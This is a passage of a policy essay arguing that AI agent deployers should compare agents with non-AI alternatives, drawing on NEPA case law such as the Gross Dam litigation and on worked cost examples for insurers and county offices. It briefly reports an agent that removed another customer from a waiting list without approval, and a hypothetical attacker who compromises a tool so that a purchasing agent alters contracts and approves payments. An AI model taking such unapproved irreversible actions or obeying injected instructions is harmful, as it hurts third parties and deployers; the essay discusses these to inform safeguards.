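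Reviews also go out of date. Since 2023, NEPA has let agencies rely on a programme-wide review for five years unless substantial new circumstances arise, which is far too long for software that changes every few months.

The Supreme Court set the test for reopening an impact statement in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), a dispute over a partly built dam. An agency must supplement its statement if part of the action is still to come and new information shows significant effects that the agency hasn't considered. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the court held that this duty ends once the action is complete. The Bureau of Land Management had already approved its land-use plan, so a rise in off-road driving didn't oblige it to reopen the review.

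That rule would be nearly useless in an AI law. If the "action" is launching the agent, the duty to reopen ends on launch day, when the agent has only begun to change. The law should define the action as using the system, which continues until the deployer turns it off.

### Five possible triggers

The most familiar trigger for the duty is a decision's legal effect on a person. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, but only those "based solely" on automated processing, so a deployer may try to avoid the restriction by having a clerk click "approve". An AI law should also cover systems that recommend such decisions or rank the people affected by them.

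A list of high-risk uses is quicker to apply, and deployers know in advance whether the duty covers them. But lists have gaps. The EU AI Act's list includes hiring and public benefits, and the only insurance uses it covers are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so an agent that pays or refuses home insurance claims isn't on it.

A trigger based on irreversible action depends on what an agent can do, which may go well beyond its assigned task. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user hadn't approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. IMDA counts payments, permanent deletions and sent messages as irreversible. A duty using that list would cover every agent with an email account, so the trigger needs a minimum level of harm, such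 as a payment above a set sum or a message that ends someone's benefit.

A related trigger is the money or systems an AI agent can reach, which an auditor can determine from its permissions. This trigger is useful when nobody can estimate the odds of a disaster. NEPA gives agencies little guidance on unlikely but catastrophic effects, and Tsuda's *Administrative Bulkheads* proposes a presumption, which the agency could rebut, that an effect is significant if it could spread beyond one locality. Similarly, an AI agent that could empty a bank account or corrupt records that other organisations depend on would need a comparison with non-AI alternatives, even if the chance of either was unknown.

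The number of people affected is a poor trigger on its own, because it would cover a widely used spell checker but could miss a system that wrongfully evicts one family. It is more useful for deciding how thorough the comparison must be, much as Canada uses impact levels to set the requirements for its federal systems.

The table applies the triggers to five deployments.

| Deployment | Legal effect | On the EU list | Irreversible harm | Reach | People affected | Comparison needed? |
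|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcriber | No | No | No | Recordings | Staff | No |
| Agent that resets staff passwords | No | No | Unlikely | Ordinary accounts | All staff | No, with limits |
| Tool that ranks job applicants | In practice | Yes | Lost jobs | Applications | Thousands | Yes |
| Purchasing agent | Rarely | No | Payments, contracts | Finance, email, contracts | Few | Yes |
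| Agent that pays home insurance claims | Yes | No | Payments, late repairs | Claims fund | Thousands | Yes, in full |

Irreversible harm is the only trigger that covers all three deployments that need a comparison. The list omits the purchasing agent and the claims agent, and a test of legal effect usually omits the purchasing agent. But irreversible harm is the easiest trigger to dispute, since a deployer could argue that a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. Any one of the first four triggers should therefore be enough for the duty to apply.

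The password agent is exempt only while it can't access administrators' accounts, since an attacker who tricked it into resetting one could take over the network. The software company Dayos set similar limits, according to a case study that IMDA published. Before launching an agent for IT requests, it scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check the agent's work. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and it may not handle the last 10%, which includes changes to permissions. Sorting an agent's actions this way is more precise than sorting whole systems, and a law could allow it if the software enforces the limits, since instructing the agent to follow them wouldn't be enough.

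### Agents that change after launch

An AI agent tends to gain permissions after deployment, whereas a dam stays roughly as its engineers designed it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical organisation that lets an agent handle purchasing, gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments while the logs look normal.

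The agencies advise starting with little access and adding more in stages. This is sensible security, but it splits the project into a series of permissions, each of which can look too small to review. The first comparison should cover the most access the deployer expects to give the agent, and any access beyond that should reopen the comparison.

Updates are harder to deal with because the developer can replace the underlying model, and change how the county's agent behaves overnight, without the deployer deciding anything. NCSC-IE (2026), Ireland's cyber security centre, warns that model updates can change a system's behaviour and create new vulnerabilities after deployment. IMDA recommends that organisations define what triggers a new review, including model updates, new tools, worse performance and changes in the law, and that they review minor changes more lightly.

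Repeating the whole comparison after every update would be wasteful. The county could instead keep several hundred old applications to which it knows the right answers, run the updated agent on them before it handles live cases, and reopen the comparison only if the results are clearly worse. It would need a contract that gives it notice of updates and time to test them. A rule might read:

> A deployer shall repeat the comparison before giving an AI system any permission that the last comparison did not cover, and whenever testing or use shows more errors than the deployer assumed in that comparison.

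Improvements in the alternatives should count as well. If fixed-rule software becomes good enough to clear the backlog, the case for the agent is weaker even though the agent hasn't changed. A review every year or two would catch such changes.

AI also arrives inside software that the deployer already owns, so there is no new purchase to review. A payroll supplier might add an agent to its next release, for example. In another of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD confines agents in outside suppliers' software to that software by default, so they can't act across MSD's other systems. A law could treat turning on an added AI feature as a deployment. For covered uses, it would also have to make suppliers ship the feature switched off, or the deployer might never decide whether to use it.

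### Official advice on whether to use an agent

Some governments now advise organisations to consider doing without an agent. IMDA tells deployers that some uses "may be better served by deterministic workflows", meaning software that follows fixed steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further, recommending agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and suggesting that organisations consider other solutions to repetitive work, including cutting the process altogether. In a post reprinted by New Business, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of those partners, told organisations to ask whether they really need AI or could simplify, remove or automate the process in a less risky way. Its later advice, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, adds that organisations should regularly reassess how much autonomy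 their agents have.

Under the five countries' advice, the county shouldn't use an agent to decide who gets help with rent, because the decision is sensitive and not low-risk. But IMDA would accept the agent if people approved the important steps and the county judged the remaining risk tolerable.

All of this is close to an alternatives duty, but none of it requires a written comparison, and a deployer can ignore it without penalty. Singapore's framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. IMDA asks deployers to weigh an agent's risks against its benefits, but an agent can pass that test even when a shorter form would work better. IMDA's Dayos case study reports that the new agent saved $121,000 a year in licences for the old ticketing software, but it doesn't compare the agent with a self-service password-reset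 page, which many offices have used for years.

### Reaching private firms

NEPA reaches private projects through permits and public money, but a firm that installs an AI claims agent usually needs neither. A legislature can still impose the duty on the firm directly, but without a permit process, no official would have to see the comparison, and a firm might skip it without being noticed. Existing institutions could check that firms make the comparison.

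Procurement is the easiest place to start, though it covers only public bodies and their suppliers. Purchasing officers already need a file of documents before they sign a contract, and they can refuse to sign if the comparison with non-AI alternatives is missing. The rule would also have to cover free products and trials, such as the Palantir software used in New Orleans.

Banks, insurers and hospitals already hold licences, and their regulators can inspect their records. An insurance regulator could require insurers to keep a comparison on file for every AI claims agent, and could read a sample each year. It knows roughly what human claims handlers cost and how often customers complain, so it could spot an implausible figure. Requiring approval of each deployment as a licence condition would be stronger, but doing so beyond the short list of uses that need prior approval would recreate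 the queue that overwhelmed REACH.

Liability insurers could ask for a comparison with non-AI alternatives before covering an agent, and they can act faster than a legislature. But they are concerned with claims they might have to pay. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a ranking tool will rarely find out, let alone sue, so the insurer has little reason to ask whether a recruiter would have done better. Insurance suits the purchasing agent, because its mistakes cost the deployer money.

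Many employers, landlords and shops fall outside all of these arrangements. The law would need to give a general regulator, such as the data protection or employment authority, the power to demand the comparison from them after a complaint. The law should also require deployers to tell people when a covered system was used in deciding their case, because otherwise few would know to complain.

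## Stating the purpose and choosing the options

An alternative has to meet the stated purpose, so a deployer that already wants a particular product can rule out the alternatives by stating the purpose narrowly. American courts have disagreed for more than thirty years about how narrowly proposers may define a project's purpose.

### How far courts defer to the proposer

Proposers like to cite *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991). A cargo airline, Burlington Air Express, wanted to move its hub from Fort Wayne, Indiana, to Toledo, Ohio, and Toledo needed federal approval to expand its airport. The Federal Aviation Administration studied only two options in detail, approving the expansion or doing nothing. Neighbours argued that it should have considered other airports. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, because the agency had defined its goal as helping to launch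 a cargo hub in Toledo, and a hub in another city couldn't do that. But the court also said that an agency may not define its goals so narrowly that only one option could meet them, because that would make the impact statement a "foreordained formality". One judge dissented because the agency hadn't examined the airline's reasons for ruling out other cities.

Six years later, another appeals court was much less trusting. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply water to itself and a neighbouring water district. The Army Corps of Engineers defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, which ruled out any smaller source that could serve only one of them. In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the court found that the Corps had never asked whether the city and the district needed to share a source. It warned that an agency could evade the law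 by contriving a purpose "so slender" that it excludes every competing option.

*National Parks Conservation Association v. Bureau of Land Management* (2010) concerned whose needs an agency may use to define a project's purpose. The company Kaiser wanted to turn a disused iron mine near Joshua Tree National Park in California into a huge landfill, which required a land exchange with the bureau. The bureau's statement of purpose listed four needs. One was the public's need for more landfill space in the region, and the other three were Kaiser's own, including a long-term income from the site and a use for its mining leftovers. The court held that the bureau had built the purpose around the company's interests, which made the land exchange a foregone conclusion.

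All three rulings forbid an unreasonably narrow purpose, but they differ in how closely the judges examined the proposer's reasons. A company that stated its purpose as "launch an AI claims service" might satisfy the Burlington judges, who accepted the place the applicant had chosen. The Simmons judges would have asked why the service needed AI.

### The Gross Dam litigation

The most expensive recent dispute over a purpose statement is about Gross Dam, northwest of Denver. The city's utility, Denver Water, runs two separate networks of reservoirs and pipes, a southern one that serves 90% of its customers and a northern one that serves the rest. In 2002, a consultant forecast that demand would exceed supply by 2016. Denver Water also feared losing the southern network to a disaster, and its northern treatment plant had come close to running out of water several times. In 2003, it approached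 the Corps for a wetlands permit and proposed to solve all these problems by enlarging one reservoir.

Others thought the problems could be solved separately. Colorado Trout Unlimited, a conservation group, pointed to a pipeline between the two networks that could have eased the imbalance without a bigger dam, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order on Petition for Review of Agency Action* (2024). Denver Water could have looked for extra water wherever it did the least damage. The Environmental Protection Agency, which wrote the wetlands test, repeatedly told the Corps that the needs were independent and that requiring one project to meet them all would hide options that were less harmful. The Corps replied that the needs were "interconnected". It defined the purpose as delivering 18,000 acre-feet of reliable new water a year (about 5.9 billion gallons)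 to the northern plant and to customers upstream of it.

It then had 303 options to sort. An initial screen left 42, which the Corps combined into 34 complete schemes of water source, reservoir and pipes. A cost limit reduced these to 14, and a ranking of environmental damage reduced them to five. All five enlarged Gross Dam. Nineteen of the rejected options would have avoided wetlands, and the Corps had dropped them only because they couldn't supply the northern plant.

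The screening's deadline and cost estimates also deserve a reviewer's attention. The Corps rejected options that couldn't deliver water by 2016. Denver Water's own efforts later pushed the forecast shortage back to 2022, and it didn't finish the dam until 2026, so the winning option missed both dates. The Corps also estimated the cost of permits and environmental repairs at half of each scheme's construction cost, without justifying that proportion. The impact statement put the chosen project at $148.7 million, while Denver Water gave the federal energy regulator a figure of about $380 million. The final cost was about $600 million according to the court record, and over $800 million according to the project's opponents. The ranking could still be right if the rejected schemes would have overrun just as badly, but nobody can tell from the record.

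The Corps issued the permit in 2017. Six environmental groups sued in December 2018, and it took almost four years to settle which court should hear the case. When an appeals court decided that in September 2022, construction had been under way for five months.

Judge Christine Arguello ruled for the groups in October 2024. She accepted that Denver Water needed some new water and that its northern plant was vulnerable in a drought. But she found nothing in the record to explain why a single project had to fix both problems, and she held that the purpose was too narrow. The purpose also mattered under the wetlands test, because it partly determines whether an alternative is practicable. The Corps had written a broad "basic" purpose (more water) and a much narrower "overall" purpose that included the northern plant, and had used the narrow one to reject options. Judge Arguello followed the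 EPA, which had treated the two terms as synonyms for decades. Under the broad purpose, the nineteen options were candidates again, and the Corps had almost no evidence against them. She also faulted the Corps for its cost estimates and for failing to quantify how climate change would affect the water supply.

In April 2025 she cancelled the permit, temporarily stopped construction and permanently barred Denver Water from enlarging the reservoir. ELR's *Save the Colorado v. Semonite* (2025) summarises the order as finding the violations serious enough that the Corps had to redefine the purpose and consider the options it had eliminated without analysis. By then the old dam was partly demolished and the new one stood at about 60% of its final height. Engineers testified that leaving it like that would be risky, although the groups' expert thought the danger over two years was negligible. In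 May the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order on Permanent Injunction Regarding Dam Construction* (2025) let Denver Water finish the dam but kept the ban on enlarging the reservoir. The utility therefore completed a dam 131 feet higher than the old one, but wasn't allowed to store the additional 77,000 acre-feet of water the dam could hold.

The Tenth Circuit reversed the ruling on 15 September 2026. It held that the Corps may include a project's "multiple related purposes" in the purpose statement, and that the Corps's judgments on cost and climate were reasonable and supported by the record. According to The Climate Litigation Database's *Save the Colorado v. Semonite*, the judges applied a deferential standard of review, which they said "carries even more deference" for claims under the National Environmental Policy Act. They accepted the Corps's reasons for not using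 quantitative models of stream flow, lifted the ban on enlarging the reservoir and ordered judgment against the groups.

Combining needs can be reasonable, because one structure that meets two needs may do less damage than two structures. Denver Water's lawyer also argued at the hearing that raising an existing dam limits the harm. But the Corps never fully studied a pipeline combined with a source of water elsewhere, so its impact statement can't show whether the dam was better. The Tenth Circuit's ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Simmons*, in which the Corps lost because it had combined two users' needs without asking whether it had to.

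The wetlands test puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but the Gross Dam case suggests that this burden is light if the applicant can add requirements to the purpose until one option is left. An AI deployer could do it easily. The county benefits office might say that it needs to clear its backlog, answer applicants at any hour and modernise its services. Clerks could clear the backlog and a recorded phone line could answer simple questions at night, but only an agent does everything on the list. Since courts may defer to a combined purpose, the legislature should deal with it directly:

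> A deployer shall state each need as a measurable result, without naming a technology. If it states several needs, it shall compare ways of meeting them separately with ways of meeting them together.

The county could still choose the agent because it meets three needs at once, but the county would have to show that the agent is better than the clerks and the phone line combined.

### Rewriting an AI purpose statement

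Take an insurer whose project plan begins "deploy an agent for claims". To find the need behind that plan, the insurer has to ask what is going wrong now and for whom. Suppose it finds that a typical home insurance claim takes 35 working days, that families are living in hotels while they wait, and that 4% of refusals are wrong. It could then write:

> By the end of next year, decide 90% of home insurance claims within 15 working days, with no more than 2% of refusals found wrong when a senior claims handler rechecks a random sample.

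People, software or both could meet this target. The statement includes accuracy as well as speed because an insurer can meet any deadline by refusing everyone. It sets rechecking a sample of decisions as the measure of accuracy, because counting successful appeals would miss the many people who are wrongly refused and never appeal.

A deployer can still rig a measurable need by setting a target that only automation can meet. If the insurer had written "within 60 seconds", only an automated system would qualify. The insurer should have to give evidence for its target, much as chemical companies must now, under REACH, justify the level of performance they ask for. Evidence that complaints rise sharply after the third week would justify 15 days, but the insurer would probably struggle to justify 60 seconds for a kitchen fire claim.

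It also matters who helps write the statement. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, argues that organisations increasingly treat AI as inevitable and consult people only on how to build it. The paper cites a review of 80 AI projects that had invited outsiders to take part, only ten of which had involved them in setting the system's scope and purpose. The insurer could publish a draft of its purpose statement before it lists any options, and ask claims handlers and policyholders what it has missed. Publishing early isn't enough by itself. The Corps asked for comments on the scope of the Gross Dam project in 2003 and received detailed objections to the combined purpose, but kept that purpose. A deployer should also have to answer each serious objection with a reason.

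### Listing the options

*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Morton* (1972), the source of the "crystal ball" remark, is still the best guide to how widely to search for alternatives. The Interior Department wanted to lease seabed off Louisiana for oil and gas drilling. The court rejected the government's argument that the department could leave out options it had no power to adopt, such as ending import quotas to get more oil. Congress and the President would also read the impact statement, and they could change the quotas. The judges added that the department shouldn't drop an option merely because it solves only part of the problem, since a partial solution might allow a smaller lease sale.

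Agencies have not always followed this advice. When the Corps screened the options for Gross Dam, one flaw it treated as fatal was that an option would "require Congressional action". The current statute doesn't mention options outside the agency's power, and the regulations that required agencies to consider them are no longer in force.

An AI law could restore the principle within limits. The county's application form may be long because state rules require six documents, and the county can't change those rules. It should still list a shorter form as an option and name the state department that would have to agree. If fifty counties do the same, the department will learn that the long form is one reason they are all buying agents. A small landlord, though, shouldn't have to study a reform of housing law. A workable limit would be to require an option outside the deployer's control only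 when someone with the power to adopt it is likely to receive the comparison.

Partial solutions matter even more for AI, because most non-AI options solve only part of the problem. More staff might clear half of the insurer's backlog, and a better form might clear another third. If the insurer tests each option against the whole target, both will fail, and the agent will be chosen over options that nobody would have used alone. The insurer should therefore test the partial options together before rejecting any of them.

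A straw man is an option the proposer includes only so that it can lose. The eight options below would give the insurer a reasonable range, but each has a straw-man version that looks similar on paper and couldn't win.

| Option | Fair version | Straw man |
|---|---|---|
| Present practice | Today's handlers, with leavers replaced | A team that shrinks because the insurer has frozen hiring |
| More staff | Ten trained handlers, hired before the storm season | Enough handlers to match an agent's speed at 3 a.m. |
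| Process change | Ask for photographs and receipts on the first call | A shorter form that leaves out the useful questions |
| Fixed rules | Software pays small, fully documented claims and passes on the rest | Software that must decide every claim |
| AI that only advises | AI summarises the file and a handler decides | AI adds a summary but the handler repeats all the work |
| Agent with narrow permissions | Agent pays claims below a set sum and can't refuse any | Agent that needs approval for every step |
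| Delay | Wait a year for other insurers' results, with temporary staff | Wait a year with no extra help |
| No deployment | Reject the agent and estimate what the insurer would do instead | Assume that customers wait forever |

The option of an agent with narrow permissions is easy to overlook. If the agent can pay claims but not refuse them, a person still handles any claim whose refusal could leave a family without money for repairs. The agent's mistakes would mostly be overpayments, which cost the insurer.

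Present practice and no deployment can differ, though they may look identical. Ahmad cites the Bureau of Land Management's advice that "no action" can mean continuing under the existing plan or rejecting an application, and these can lead to different results. Under present practice, the insurer keeps its current team and methods. If it rejects the agent for good, it may hire more people, send claims to a contractor or stop selling policies in areas prone to flooding. The comparison should include both options whenever the insurer would do something different after giving up on the agent.

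Another trick is to pad the list with options that barely differ. Judge Arguello cited an earlier ruling, *Friends of Yosemite Valley v. Kempthorne* (2008), in which an appeals court rejected a set of alternatives as "virtually indistinguishable from each other". An obvious AI equivalent would be a list of five agents from five vendors. A reader can often detect a straw man by asking whether a small change would remove the reason for rejecting it. If the insurer rejects fixed-rule software because it can't judge water damage, the obvious fix is to send water damage to a person.

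The AI options also need fair descriptions, and proposers tend to leave out the human work an AI system creates. Gautam describes a Danish hospital study in which clinicians had to record patient data in new ways because of an AI system, although their existing methods were adequate for their purposes. If handlers at the insurer would have to retype notes so that the agent can read them, the description of the agent should include the hours this takes.

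### When to stop searching

No list of options is complete, and each extra option costs money to study. *The National Environmental Policy Act and the Value of Information* (Masinter, 2020) proposes using a method from decision theory to decide when to stop looking. The value of information is the difference between the expected result of deciding with it and the expected result of deciding without it. If that value exceeds the cost of getting the information, the agency should look further.

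Suppose the insurer values the agent at $300,000 a year after allowing for its mistakes. A better claims process would be worth $500,000 if it worked and nothing if it didn't, and the insurer puts the chance of success at 30%. Without more information it would buy the agent, because 30% of $500,000 is only $150,000. Now suppose a short trial would reveal for certain whether the process works. There is a 30% chance that the insurer would switch and gain $500,000, and a 70% chance that it would buy the agent anyway and gain $300,000:

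0.3 × $500,000 + 0.7 × $300,000 = $360,000

The trial is therefore worth up to $60,000 in the first year. The insurer should run it if it costs $20,000 but not if it costs $100,000.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the search for alternatives never ends. It also shows why an option that looks unlikely to win can still deserve a test. But the result depends heavily on guesses by the organisation that wants the agent. If the insurer put the chance of success at 5%, the trial would be worth only $10,000, less than the $20,000 it costs, and the insurer could justify skipping it. The insurer also has to estimate the cost of a wrongful refusal. It should publish both figures so that outsiders can challenge them.

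### Two mistakes about doing nothing

The no-action alternative is the baseline for the comparison, so a bad one distorts the assessment of every other option. Ahmad quotes an appeals court that called the baseline a "practical requirement" under NEPA rather than an independent legal one. Ahmad also argues that agencies use the no-action alternative more to move projects forward than to stop them. An AI law should explicitly require a baseline and make the deployer list the assumptions behind it.

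One mistake is to use a baseline that already includes the project. In *North Carolina Wildlife Federation v. North Carolina Department of Transportation* (2012), state and federal agencies planned a toll road of about 20 miles near Charlotte. They compared growth in the area with and without the road and found little difference. But their forecast of growth without the road came from local planners who had assumed it would be built, so both scenarios effectively included the road. When members of the public raised the problem, the agencies gave incorrect answers. A federal appeals court ruled against the agencies. They later redid the analysis, and the road opened in 2018.

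The baseline can also include effects of the AI project itself. Suppose the county director expects the agent in July and stops replacing clerks in January. By June the backlog has grown by 1,500 applications. The plan to buy the agent caused much of that growth, but all of it appears in the comparison as a result of present practice. A similar problem arises if next year's budget already includes the agent's savings, because keeping the clerks then looks like overspending. The county should use staffing from before it began planning for the agent, or estimate what staffing would have been without the plan.

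The other mistake is to claim that refusing the project would change nothing because someone else would cause the same harm. When the Bureau of Land Management leased land in Wyoming holding about two billion tons of coal, it assumed that if it refused the leases, power stations would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere and national carbon emissions would be the same. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit called this assumption irrational. Removing that much coal from the market would tend to raise its price, and some power stations would then burn less of it. The court required a new analysis but left the leases in place.

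AI companies and their customers make the same argument when they say that a competitor will deploy the system anyway. For a public body this is usually wrong on its face, because no rival office decides rent applications for the same county. A private firm has more of a point, but the effect is usually partial. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year. An agent would wrongly refuse 4% of them and its staff 2%. If it deploys the agent, it wrongly refuses 4,000 claims. If it doesn't, and a cheaper rival that uses such an agent takes 10% of its customers, the total across the same people is:

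90,000 × 2% + 10,000 × 4% = 2,200

Keeping the staff still prevents 1,800 wrongful refusals. For the competitor argument to succeed completely, the rival would have to take every customer.

The reasoning about coal prices doesn't carry over well to AI. A mine can sell each ton only once, whereas a software company can serve another customer at little extra cost, so one insurer's refusal to buy will hardly affect what its rivals pay. The argument is therefore stronger for AI when the harm doesn't depend on who the firm's customers are. If ten trading firms are about to release similar agents that could destabilise a market, one firm's restraint may make little difference. Even then, that firm should have to identify who else would deploy such an agent, when and on what scale, and show how much of the harm would remain if it held back. It should also consider whether its own launch would make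 the others hurry.

A firm should still consider the intermediate options, whatever its competitors plan to do. An insurer that fears losing customers to a faster rival could use fixed rules for small claims, or an AI agent authorized only to pay claims.

### A four-step method for public agencies

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, has turned much of this into a procedure for officials. Srinivasan and Laird (2025), in *To AI or Not to AI*, wrote it because most guidance tells agencies how to reduce the risks of an AI system and very little helps them decide whether to have one. They note that Virginia already requires its agencies to show that AI is the best of several options. Their method has four steps, which the county office could follow like this:

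1. **Identify the problem.** The county uses its own records, news reports and applicants' complaints to find out what is wrong, then sets a measurable goal and a baseline. It might discover that half of the 6,000 applications are waiting for a missing document.
2. **Brainstorm solutions.** It lists AI, non-AI and non-technical options, after asking other agencies what they did and holding early conversations with vendors. If missing documents are the problem, a text message reminder goes on the list.
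3. **Evaluate AI, then compare.** It tests the agent against four criteria, which the guide calls the AI Fit Assessment. These are the evidence that the system works for this use, the quality of the data, the office's readiness to run and monitor it, and the results of risk assessments. It then compares the agent with separate analyses of the other options.
4. **Document and publish.** It tells the public how it reached its decision, at least if it goes ahead with AI.

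The evidence criterion is the most useful of the four. Srinivasan and Laird report that California's employment department bought an AI system during the pandemic to detect fraudulent benefit claims, and that the department threw out 1.1 million claims because of it, over half of them genuine. A county that asked for evidence from rent applications, rather than from document processing in general, would have a better chance of spotting a product that makes such errors. Srinivasan and Laird also warn that AI tends to be poor at predicting social outcomes such as child abuse or job performance, and better at repetitive tasks and some kinds of writing. That distinction is a sensible place to start, but models improve every few months, so the county should rely on current tests of the actual product.

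The method starts with the problem rather than the product, which makes it harder to state the purpose as "deploy an agent". It also tells agencies to reconsider the decision throughout development. But officials still have to make the hardest choices, including which problems have priority and how many options are enough. The guide recommends "no-go criteria" and scoring rubrics but doesn't set a pass mark, so the county has to decide whether a 4% error rate rules the agent out. It must also decide how much weight to give a faster decision against a wrongful refusal.

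The analysis of the non-AI options is also less structured than the analysis of the agent. Srinivasan and Laird acknowledge that some of their questions won't apply to those options and that agencies may need additional analysis. An office short of time could write forty pages on the agent and only a paragraph on hiring clerks. It could avoid this by asking the same basic questions about every option, such as where it has worked before, what the office would need to run it, and whom its mistakes would hurt.

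The guide's publication advice also has a gap, because it asks agencies to document the uses they approve but only to consider documenting those they reject. Records of rejected uses are more useful to other agencies than this suggests. If a neighbouring county had cleared its backlog with reminders and dropped its plans for an agent, the director would want to know before signing a contract.

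## Comparing an AI system with the other options

After listing its options, a deployer has to find out how well each one does the job. In southern Brazil, a breast specialist used to log in to a laboratory's website and download each patient's mammogram and ultrasound reports by hand. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) built two replacements, which they compare in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*. One was fixed-rule software that follows a programmed series of clicks, and the other was an AI agent that reads the page and chooses what to click. Both collected reports for the same 69 patients on the same days, with the same rules on which documents to collect, and repeated the whole task a week later.

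The fixed-rule software made the right decision 98.9% of the time, cost 3 cents per report and took 16 seconds per patient. The agent was right 96.5% of the time, cost 19 cents per report and took 207 seconds per patient. Both handled identical cases, so easier patients can't explain the gap.

### What a fair comparison measures

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of mistakes each option makes. The two rounds included 142 reports that the doctor needed. The software found them all but also downloaded five wrong documents. The agent missed five reports and downloaded 11 wrong documents. A wrong document wastes a little of the doctor's time, but a missing mammogram report could harm the patient by delaying a diagnosis. A deployer should therefore give a separate rate for each kind of error and state who it harms.

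Errors can also fall on some groups more than others, which an overall error rate wouldn't show. Srinivasan and Laird describe AI systems that several US states and counties bought to predict child abuse. Critics argue that in some places the systems led officials to investigate poorer families at unfairly high rates.

One trial isn't enough to evaluate an agent, because it may act differently each time. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none a week later. A clinic that had tested it only on the second date would have concluded that it never misses a report. Correct results are also a better measure than completed steps. Schulz and colleagues report that both systems completed 100% of their login, search and download steps, which is hard to reconcile with the missing reports and makes the two systems look equally reliable.

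The study leaves out two things that an alternatives duty would require. It didn't measure how often the doctor made mistakes when working by hand, so we can't tell whether either system improved on present practice. And the cost per report covers computing and AI fees but not programmers' time. This probably makes the fixed-rule software look cheaper than it is, because someone has to repair it whenever the website changes, which didn't happen during the test. The agent also ran on a small, cheap model, and a stronger one might have done better.

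A deployer needs a much larger test to compare options that perform similarly. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2.5% and 2%, it would need about 14,000 cases per option if it tested each option on separate cases.

The comparison should also account for whether anyone can reverse an error. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim and pays it two weeks later, the family suffers a delay, but money sent to a fraudster usually can't be recovered. The comparison should therefore count the harm that remains after correction, and treat an error as correctable only if someone is likely to notice it.

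Finally, some failures affect many cases at once. Forty claims handlers mostly make different mistakes, whereas an agent can repeat the same mistake in every similar case. In October 2023, New York City released a chatbot to advise small businesses, and it sometimes told people that landlords could legally discriminate against applicants, according to Srinivasan and Laird. One employee making the same mistake would have misled far fewer people. California's system for detecting benefit fraud did more damage than any single clerk could have. Average error rates don't show this risk. An agent that errs in 2% of cases over ten years might err in 2% every year, or make no errors for nine years and err in 20% in the tenth.

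### A worked example

Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 small claims a year and each error costs $200. This time the agent makes fewer routine mistakes than the staff. The insurer has three options:

- **Staff alone** cost $12 per claim and get 4% wrong: $1.2 million + 4,000 × $200 = $2.0 million a year.
- **AI advice**, with staff making each decision, costs $5 per claim and gets 2.5% wrong: $0.5 million + 2,500 × $200 = $1.0 million.
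- **An agent** that decides alone costs $1 per claim and gets 2% wrong: $0.1 million + 2,000 × $200 = $0.5 million.

The agent has the lowest expected cost if mass failures are ignored. Suppose, though, that it could have one costing $20 million, for example because a fraudster discovers wording that gets any claim paid. If the yearly probability of such a failure is *p*, the agent's expected cost is $0.5 million + *p* × $20 million. That equals the cost of AI advice when *p* is 2.5%, and the cost of staff alone when *p* is 7.5%.

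| Yearly chance of mass failure | Staff alone | AI advice | Agent | Cheapest | Cheapest if AI advice is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.0m | $1.0m | $0.5m | Agent | Agent |
| 1% | $2.0m | $1.0m | $0.7m | Agent | Agent |
| 5% | $2.0m | $1.0m | $1.5m | AI advice | Agent |
| 10% | $2.0m | $1.0m | $2.5m | AI advice | Staff alone |

At 5%, an insurer that compares the agent only with its present staff will report a saving of $500,000 a year, but the agent will cost it $500,000 a year more than AI advice would. Between 2.5% and 7.5%, the agent costs less than the present staff but more than AI advice, so it comes out as the cheapest option only if the insurer leaves AI advice out of the comparison.

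The insurer's guess about *p* matters just as much, and experience with the agent won't provide a precise estimate for a long time. A probability of 2.5% means one mass failure every 40 years on average, and 7.5% means one about every 13 years. An agent with a true probability of 7.5% would have a 79% chance of getting through its first three years without one. To be 95% confident that the probability is below 2.5%, the insurer would need nearly 120 years of operation with no mass failure. It could instead combine one year's records from 120 insurers, but only if their failures were independent. If they all used the same model, one bad update could cause mass failures at all of them in the same week.

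An insurer that wants the agent can therefore write down 1% and an opponent 10%, and neither is obviously wrong. The insurer should have to publish the break-even probability and its reasons for thinking the true one is lower, and someone else should check those reasons. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose using outside assessors to avoid conflicts of interest, and they tried their method on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. An assessor who neither built nor bought the insurer's agent has less reason to accept 1%. If the deployer had the burden of proof, the insurer would lose if it couldn't show that the probability was below 2.5%.

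Limiting the size of a failure is often easier than estimating its odds. The insurer can test a cut-off switch in an afternoon, for example. If it held every payment for two days and the switch stopped the agent automatically after an unusual number of payments, the worst loss might fall to $4 million. The agent would then beat AI advice unless the yearly probability of such a failure was above 12.5%.

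The example understates the expected cost of AI advice because it assumes that staff would catch any mass failure. If they prevented only half of the loss, AI advice would cost $1.0 million + *p* × $10 million, and the break-even probability would double to 5%. If they approved whatever the AI suggested, AI advice would carry the same risk as the agent and cost more. The insurer should therefore test the staff and the AI together. It could slip some recommendations it knows are wrong into the staff's ordinary work and count how many they approve.

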